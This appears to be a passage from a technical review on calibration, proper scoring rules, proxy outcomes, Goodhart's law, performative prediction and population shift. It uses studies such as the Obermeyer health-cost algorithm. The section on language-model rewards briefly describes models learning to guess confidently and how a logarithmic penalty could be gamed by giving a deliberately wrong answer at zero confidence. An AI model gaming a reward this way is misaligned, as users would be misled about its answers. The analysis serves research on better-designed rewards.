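Ordinary training is most likely to close the gap in large language models. Developers first train these models to predict the next word (or part of a word) by minimizing log loss, usually in a single pass through a very large amount of text. With a single pass, the training loss is almost the same as the loss on new text, as the theory requires.

Developers then usually train the model further by reinforcement learning, in which it receives a reward for each whole answer it produces. For questions with a known answer, the standard reward is 1 if the answer is right and 0 otherwise. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, note that training with this reward often worsens calibration and leads to more wrong answers on other kinds of question.

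If the model's best answer has a probability p of being right, giving it scores p on average, while "I don't know" scores zero, so guessing is better even when p is 0.01. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proves that abstaining is never the best response under such grading, even if the model is unsure which answers the grader will accept. Tests of finished models create the same incentive. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) lists eight widely cited benchmarks that give no credit for expressing uncertainty, including GPQA (difficult science questions) and SWE-bench (software repairs).

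A penalty for wrong answers changes the incentive. Let a right answer earn 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −c. Answering earns p − (1 − p)c on average, which is positive when p > c/(1 + c). To make answering worthwhile only above a confidence of t, set c/(1 + c) = t, which gives

c = t/(1 − t).

The penalty is 1 for t = 0.5, 3 for t = 0.75 and 9 for t = 0.9. A model with a 60% chance of being right should answer when t = 0.5, for an average score of 0.2, and abstain in the other two cases.

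This is the threshold loss from earlier sections in different units, and it has the same limitation. With t = 0.75, a right answer gets the same score whether the model was 76% or 99% sure, so the score doesn't help a user whose threshold is 0.9.

### Adding a proper score to the reward

To serve every threshold, the model has to state its confidence. Suppose it gives an answer with confidence q, and an examiner picks t at random between 0 and 1 and counts the answer only if q exceeds t. Because squared loss gives every threshold the same weight, the average score (with the points for each t multiplied by 2(1 − t)) is

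(1 if right, 0 if wrong) − (squared error of the stated confidence).

Damani and colleagues train language models with this kind of reward, subtracting the Brier score (the squared error of a probability) from the usual reward for a right answer. If an answer has probability p of being right, the model maximizes its expected reward by stating a confidence of q = p, which gives p². With p = 0.6, the expected reward is 0.36 for stating 0.6 and 0.2 for claiming certainty. Since p² rises with p, the model also does best by giving the answer most likely to be right.

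Not every proper score would work. With a logarithmic penalty, an answer with a 20% chance of being right would earn an average reward of 0.2 − 0.5 = −0.3, even if the model reported its confidence correctly as 20%. The model could earn a higher reward, 0, by giving an answer that was certain to be wrong and reporting zero confidence. The Brier penalty is too small to create this incentive.

Damani and colleagues report that their method improves accuracy and the calibration of stated confidence. Users can also sample several answers and give more weight to those with higher stated confidence.

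Two follow-ups in 2026 vary the reward. *From Entropy to Calibrated Uncertainty* (2026) trains a 7-billion-parameter model on trivia and search questions, and compares a Brier reward with one based on entropy, a measure of how spread out probabilities are. Its Brier reward leaves out the bonus for a right answer. Used alone, such a reward would be as high when the model gives a wrong answer and is confident that it is wrong as when it gives a right answer and is confident that it is right, so it can train a model to report uncertainty but not to answer well. *RL-ARC* (October 2026) applies a Brier-based reward to the confidence a model expresses in its reasoning as well as in its answer. Its stated aim is better calibration "without substantially sacrificing accuracy", which suggests that the two can still conflict.

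This work only partly supports the practitioner's case. The models learn to state useful probabilities through ordinary training on a reward, without a multicalibration algorithm, but that reward has to include a proper score, which the standard reward lacks.

### A test based on decisions

Nearly all of these studies report calibration error, accuracy or an average loss. These metrics don't measure how much a user with a particular decision objective loses by relying on an ordinary model, which is the quantity in dispute.

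A direct test would give the same large dataset and computing budget to four methods: a network trained on log loss, the same network with temperature scaling, the same network with a multicalibration or omniprediction algorithm, and a separate network for each threshold, trained with the matching costs. Researchers would then calculate each method's average threshold loss on new cases, at thresholds from 0.01 to 0.99, for the whole population and for large groups within it. They would need to repeat this on data from a later period, since recalibration can fail when conditions change.

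If the ordinary network, with or without temperature scaling, came close to the best method at every threshold, practitioners could skip the specialized methods. If it fell behind only at extreme thresholds, banks and hospitals would need those methods, but most other users would not. For language models, researchers could score the same answers with the penalty t/(1 − t) at many values of t and check whether a model trained with a Brier reward does as well at each t as a model trained for that t alone.

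## When the recorded outcome is not the one that matters

Surrogate losses, training on the decision loss and omnipredictors all take the recorded outcome as the target, but that outcome is sometimes only a stand-in for the one that matters. Coston (2026), in *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms*, describes a recent case from the UK's Department for Work and Pensions, which wanted an algorithm to flag fraudulent benefit claims. Fraud depends on intent, which is hard to establish, so the department used inaccurate claims as the target instead, and these include honest mistakes. Independent investigations later found that the algorithm made systematically more errors for some groups, including groups defined by age and disability.

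### A bound that training cannot improve

Let y be the recorded outcome (an inaccuracy) and z the one that matters (fraud). Write p*(x) for the probability that y is 1 given the features, q(x) for the probability that z is 1, and δ for the average of |q(x) − p*(x)|. For any rule a(x), the algebra used earlier to compare real and simulated outcomes gives

E[ℓ(a(x), z)] − E[ℓ(a(x), y)] = E[Δℓ(a(x))·(q(x) − p*(x))].

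If losses lie between 0 and 1, Δℓ is never larger than 1 in absolute value, so changing the outcome changes the expected loss of any rule by at most δ. Now take a predictor p that is an omnipredictor for y with error ε, and any rule c in the comparison class:

1. The loss from following p is at most δ higher under z than under y.
2. Under y, that loss is at most ε above the loss of c.
3. The loss of c is at most δ higher under y than under z.

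Adding these up gives

E[ℓ(k(p(x)), z)] ≤ E[ℓ(c(x), z)] + ε + 2δ,

so p is an omnipredictor for the true outcome with error ε + 2δ.

Suppose half of all claims are simple and half are complicated. Among simple claims, 10% contain an inaccuracy, which is always fraud. Among complicated claims, 60% contain an inaccuracy and 10% are fraudulent. Then δ is 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Suppose an official loses 1 by investigating an honest claim or passing a fraudulent one, and knows the exact probability of inaccuracy for each kind of claim. If the official treats that probability as the probability of fraud, they investigate only the complicated claims and lose 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.5 on average. Investigating nobody would lose 0.1. The difference of 0.4 is within the limit of 2δ = 0.5.

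Calibration to the recorded outcome cannot reduce δ, because δ depends only on p* and q, not on the predictor. If every inaccuracy in the complicated claims were fraud, the features, recorded outcomes and trained predictor would be the same, but δ would be zero. No algorithm given only x and y can distinguish the two cases. More data, a richer class or multicalibration can reduce only ε.

Some mismatches are easy to correct if someone knows about them. If auditors catch half of all frauds, regardless of the claim's features, then doubling the forecast probability of a detected fraud gives the probability of fraud. This correction fails when the detection rate varies with the features in an unknown way.

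### Predicting cost in place of need

A well-documented case is an algorithm that US health systems used to choose patients for programmes offering extra care. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, obtained its scores for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital. The algorithm used one year of each patient's insurance claims to predict their total medical costs the following year. It did not use race. The hospital automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile for the programme and referred those above the 55th to their doctors for consideration.

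The score was a well-calibrated forecast of cost for both groups. In the top 5% of scores, Black patients cost $35,541 on average and White patients $34,059. But at the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average, compared with 3.8 for White patients. At the same score, Black patients also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients cost an average of $1,801 less a year than White patients, so an accurate forecast of cost understated Black patients' need. Obermeyer and colleagues attribute the difference in cost to unequal access to care and to how the health system treats Black patients.

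To measure the effect on enrolment, Obermeyer and colleagues simulated replacing healthier White patients above the 97th percentile with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally healthy. The share of Black patients above the threshold rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. They also trained three new models in the same way on different labels, and looked at the 3% of patients whom each model scored highest:

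| Label | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Changing the label nearly doubled the share of Black patients but captured less of the total cost. That share was still well below the simulation's 46.5%, partly because the simulation used patients' actual health, which can't be known in advance. Doctors' judgement made little difference. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black, compared with 18.3% if the hospital had picked at random among patients with similar scores.

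The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. It then worked with the researchers on a label that combined health with cost, which reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758. They kept the features and training process the same, so the improvement came from the label alone.

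The number of chronic conditions is still a proxy. It probably understates the needs of people who see doctors less often, because some of their illnesses are undiagnosed. It also measures how sick patients are, whereas the programme is meant for those it would help most. Obermeyer and colleagues note that health systems assume the sickest patients are the ones who would benefit most.

Excluding race from the features did not prevent the bias, because other features can carry the same information. *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings* (2026) calculates how much label bias a perfect model would reproduce when scoring applications. Suppose reviewers overrate men by 0.5 points on average, and the excess depends only on sex. Suppose also that rewriting an application to look male instead of female raises the probability that the applicant is a man from 0.2 to 0.8. The model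 will then add 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 points to the rewritten application's score. Features that reveal less about sex would transmit less of the bias, so a model that predicts the recorded ratings less accurately may be better.

### Measuring the mismatch

Evaluating a predictor against the recorded outcome cannot reveal that the recorded outcome is not the one that matters. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) uses the health algorithm as an example.

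The most useful data would be a random sample of cases with both outcomes. If y and z differ in a share d of the sample, then δ is at most about d, because the two probabilities at any x cannot differ by more than the chance that y and z differ there. For a lower limit, an analyst can split the sample into large groups, compare the averages of y and z in each, and take the weighted average of the absolute differences. In the invented example, investigators who looked closely at 1,000 random claims would find about 250 honest mistakes. If the investigators separated simple claims from complicated ones, both limits would be about 0.25. The sample must include claims that the algorithm didn't flag, or it will leave out the frauds with no suspicious features.

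A learner can use the same sample to help correct the predictor by adding the existing forecast as a feature and training on z with any of the three approaches. If the old forecast is still informative, this takes far fewer cases than training from scratch.

When nobody can observe z, the next best thing is an independent measure of it. *RISED* (2026), a framework for evaluating medical AI before deployment, sets three conditions for a measure of need:

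- It must not be calculated from the training label, or from the features used to construct that label.
- A clinician must be able to defend it as a measure of need instead of use of services.
- It must come from outside the model's own data pipeline.

If no available measure meets all three, *RISED* treats the audit as informative only, and advises finding a better measure before drawing a verdict.

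Coston proposes a test that doesn't require the true outcome. It compares how well the model predicts one or more acceptable proxies with how well it predicts something it should not predict, such as race, after recalibrating the forecasts for each. If the loss for race isn't clearly higher, the test does not support the claim that the model predicts what its designers intended. In an admissions example, the model passed the test for gender but not for race. However, a model can pass and still have a large δ. For example, a forecast of inaccurate claims might pass because it predicts inaccuracy much better than disability, but this wouldn't show how many of the inaccuracies were fraud.

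Even a predictor trained on the right kind of outcome needs detailed checking. In *Where Is a Prediction Model Miscalibrated, and for Whom?*, Modenesi, Chen and colleagues (2026) used a public synthetic version of the data to convert the health-cost score into a forecast of chronic illness. The forecast had no detectable error overall, but it was too low for the sickest third of cases and too high for the rest. Black patients were over-represented in that third, and a gap between Black and White patients remained within it.

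### When pushing a proxy harder does harm

The 2δ bound is an average over all cases. A programme that selects only a few cases can do much worse among those it selects, because the cases with the highest forecasts are often those where the proxy overstates the goal most. If δ is 0.01 and the programme takes 3% of cases, the mismatch among them could average 0.33. Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target, is partly about this effect.

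We can write the proxy as M = G + ξ, where G is the goal and ξ is the discrepancy. The user keeps only the options with M above a threshold m, and optimizes harder by raising m.

Suppose G and ξ are jointly normal with means of zero, variances a and b, and covariance c. The average of G at a given value of M then lies on the regression line, whose slope is the covariance of G and M divided by the variance of M:

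E[G | M] = M·(a + c)/(a + b + 2c).

Averaging over the selected options gives

E[G | M > m] = E[M | M > m]·(a + c)/(a + b + 2c).

Since E[M | M > m] is always above m, the goal keeps rising with the threshold as long as a + c is positive. This always holds if G and ξ are independent, because c is then zero. With a = 1 and b = 0.25, each extra point of M brings 0.8 points of G on average. The correlation between G and M falls from 0.89 among all options to about 0.53 among the top 1%, so the proxy is worse at ranking the best options, but raising the threshold still increases G on average. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) call this case benign in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*.

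They assume that G has a larger variance than ξ, which guarantees that a + c is positive. Without that assumption, the goal can fall as the proxy rises, even with normal distributions. If a = 1, b = 4 and c = −1.5, the slope is −0.25, so the goal falls by a quarter of a point for every extra point of the proxy.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, show that the result also depends on how often ξ is extremely large. Suppose G is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and ξ is independent of it. An option with goal g passes the threshold if ξ exceeds m − g, so good options need less luck than bad ones. How much this helps them depends on the distribution of ξ:

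- **Exponential.** If ξ has a mean of 0.15, an option with G = 1 is about 790 times as likely to pass as one with G = 0, at every threshold above 1. Raising the threshold further doesn't change the mix of options, so the average goal stays the same.
- **Power law.** Suppose the chance that ξ exceeds s is (0.1/s)^2.5 for s above 0.1. The best option is then 5.7 times as likely to pass as the worst at m = 2, but only 1.3 times as likely at m = 11. Almost everything that passes a very high threshold does so by luck, and the average goal falls back towards 0.5, as if the user had chosen at random.

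In all three rows of the table below, the correlation between proxy and goal is 0.89 before selection.

| Discrepancy | Average goal with no selection | Top 11% | Top 0.14% | Top 1 in 110,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal (goal normal, standard deviation 1) | 0 | 1.5 | 2.9 | 4.0 |
| Exponential (goal between 0 and 1) | 0.5 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Power law (goal between 0 and 1) | 0.5 | 0.90 | 0.64 | 0.52 |

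El-Mhamdi and Hoang call Goodhart's law weak when further selection is useless and strong when it is harmful. As a rough rule, they advise against selecting a fraction of the options smaller than √(1/ρ² − 1), where ρ is the overall correlation. When ρ is 0.89, that limit is about half of all options. This is too cautious for the power-law example, where the goal rises until the user selects only about the top 11%.

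If the goal also follows a power law, the proxy becomes an excellent guide at its highest values when extreme values of the goal are more common than extreme discrepancies. When extreme discrepancies are more common, proxy and goal become negatively correlated in that range.

When the discrepancy is independent of the goal, selection in the power-law example is, at worst, no better than random choice. Without independence, selection can do much worse. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which worse options have discrepancies with heavier tails, and selection drives the average value of the goal down without limit. This happens even though the discrepancy has a mean of zero and the same small variance at every value of the goal.

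Majka and El-Mhamdi give an example in which the goal is never negative and large discrepancies occur mostly when the goal is close to zero. For a high threshold m, the average goal is proportional to 1/m^(b − 1), where b is the exponent of the power law, so with b = 3 doubling the threshold cuts the average to a quarter. A lighter tail (a larger b) makes the average fall faster, the reverse of what one might expect from the independent case. They reserve "strong" for cases like this, where the goal approaches its minimum. By their definitions, the power-law example in the table is only weak.

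These theorems describe particular distributions, mostly in the limit of extreme selection, so they show what can happen, not how common it is. *Take Goodhart Seriously* argues that nobody can locate the turning point in advance, and that developers of general-purpose AI should therefore limit how far they optimise their systems. A hospital or bank that has data on the true outcome for some cases can look for the turning point by plotting the average value of the goal at several thresholds. But it will have the fewest cases at the highest thresholds, where heavy tails do the most damage.

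If the recorded yes-or-no outcome is the right one, lowering a proper loss far enough makes every user's decisions nearly optimal, even when that loss differs in shape from the user's own. But lowering the loss on the wrong outcome only improves the forecast of y, and post-processing cannot separate G from ξ.

### Outcomes that depend on the action

A proxy can also fail because the evaluation ignores the effects of using the algorithm. El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulated a recommender system whose designers underestimated how strongly its suggestions would shape users' preferences. Across 100,000 versions of the algorithm, the designers' measure correlated with users' actual satisfaction at 0.8. But the version that scored highest on the measure produced less than 2% as much satisfaction as the best version.

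In *Making Decisions under Outcome Performativity*, Kim and Perdomo (2022) study predictions that change the outcomes they are meant to forecast. Their example is the early-warning systems that US schools use to find students who may not graduate. If a school helps a flagged student and the student graduates as a result, the forecast will look wrong.

Retraining may not solve this. Suppose at-risk students graduate 50% of the time without tutoring and 70% of the time with it, and the school tutors anyone with a forecast below 60%. In the first year the forecast is 50%, so the school tutors these students and 70% graduate. A model retrained on that year's records forecasts 70%, so the school stops the tutoring and the rate falls back to 50%. If it retrains every year, the school keeps switching between the two policies, even though each model is perfectly calibrated to the records it learned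 from.

Kim and Perdomo solve this by forecasting the outcome separately for each possible action. The true probability becomes p*(x, a), where a is the action, and the predictor estimates a 50% chance of graduating without tutoring and 70% with it. Schools with different losses can use the same predictor, each choosing the action with the lowest expected loss. If failing to graduate has a loss of 1 and tutoring adds 0.1, the expected loss is 0.4 with tutoring and 0.5 without, so the school should offer it. If tutoring adds 0.3, the expected loss with it is 0.6, so the school should not.

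A performative omnipredictor is an omnipredictor for this setting, where each rule's outcomes depend on its own actions. Kim and Perdomo show that such predictors exist for any family of bounded losses, including losses that encode opposite goals. Their proof again uses decision OI and hypothesis OI, with simulated outcomes drawn from the forecast for the action taken. The predictor's size depends on the complexity of the losses and rules, but not on the complexity of p*.

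Fitting an ordinary model to x and a isn't always enough. In one of their examples, x and a each equal −1 or 1, and p*(x, a) = 0.5 + βxa. With β = 0.3, choosing a = x gives a positive outcome 80% of the time, and choosing a = −x gives one 20% of the time. But in data with randomly chosen actions, neither x nor a alone is correlated with the outcome, so a logistic regression on x and a forecasts 0.5 for every x and a. Hypothesis OI detects the failure, because the rule a = x has a success rate of 80% with real outcomes and 50% with simulated ones. Adding the product xa to the regression would fix this example, but in general nobody knows which terms to add.

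The method requires data with randomly assigned actions. Past records may be useless, since a school that has tutored every at-risk student doesn't know how those students would have done without tutoring. Kim and Perdomo leave open how to learn these predictors from ordinary records. To detect a difference as large as 50% versus 70%, a school would need about 90 students in each group (for the usual 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detection). Randomising is easiest to justify when there are too few places for everyone who might benefit.

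The same data would address the remaining problem with the health programme, which is that neither cost nor the number of chronic conditions measures how much the programme would benefit a patient. That benefit is the difference between two forecasts for the patient, one with extra care and one without.

Kim and Perdomo assume that an action taken on one person affects only that person's outcome. Their guarantee doesn't cover cases where applicants change their features to get a better decision, or where a policy changes who applies.

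### Populations that change after training

A predictor may also be used in a population with a different mix of people. Suppose half of a hospital's patients are younger, with a 10% risk, and half are older, with a 50% risk. A forecast of 30% for everyone is calibrated there. In a clinic where 90% of patients are older, the average risk is 46%, so the same forecast is 16 percentage points too low.

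Kim, Kern and colleagues (2022), in *Universal adaptability*, show that multiaccuracy can prevent this error. Let w(x) be how many times as common patients with features x are in the new population as in the old. If the relation between features and outcomes stays the same, then

average forecast error in the new population = E[w(x)·(y − p(x))] in the old one.

In the example, w is 0.2 for younger patients and 1.8 for older ones, and the right-hand side is 0.5 × 0.2 × (−0.2) + 0.5 × 1.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. If the predictor's errors are nearly uncorrelated with w, the average forecast is nearly right in the new population. A learner can require this low correlation for a class of possible functions w, without knowing which population will come next. The usual alternative, propensity scoring, estimates w and reweights the old data for each new population.

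Kim and colleagues tested the idea by predicting deaths over 15 years. They trained on a US health survey of about 20,000 adults, where the death rate was 27.7%, and tested on another with a different demographic mix, where it was 17.6%. A random forest's estimate of the new rate was off by 1.1 percentage points, and correcting the forest for multiaccuracy reduced this to 0.5. The correction also reduced the error in 11 of 12 demographic groups, but raised it from 0.5 to 2.2 points for people aged 75 and over. In a second experiment, on voting, a correction based on decision trees did badly when the change in population followed a logistic curve, so the guarantee depends on including the right functions.

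This theorem covers averages, such as a death rate, but not decisions. Kim and Perdomo extend it to decisions by multiplying each loss by each possible w and training an omnipredictor for the enlarged family of losses. The bound on the predictor's size then grows with the square of the largest value of w, so it is less useful for populations that were rare in the training data.

Both results assume that people with the same features have the same risk in both places. *Beyond reweighting* examined projects in which many sites repeated the same studies, and found that the relation between features and outcomes also shifted by a non-negligible amount. The shift in the features helped predict the size of the shift in this relation. But these studies tried to keep conditions the same, so hospitals and banks may see larger or less predictable changes.

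An analyst can detect a change in the mix of people from their features alone, by training a classifier to distinguish old cases from new ones. The classifier's forecasts also give an estimate of w. Detecting a change in the relation between features and outcomes requires recent outcomes as well. Detecting a move in a group's risk from 20% to 25% takes about 500 new cases from that group, and for an outcome like death within 15 years, the results may arrive too late to be useful.

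Recent outcomes can reveal an error without explaining it. Modenesi and colleagues audited APACHE IVa, a score that predicts deaths in intensive care. In a low-risk group that made up half of the stays with a prediction, it predicted more than twice the observed death rate. Such an error could arise because treatment has improved since the score was developed, because hospitals differ, or because doctors act on the score. To distinguish the effect of doctors acting on the score from the other two causes, a hospital would again need some random variation in whether doctors see it.
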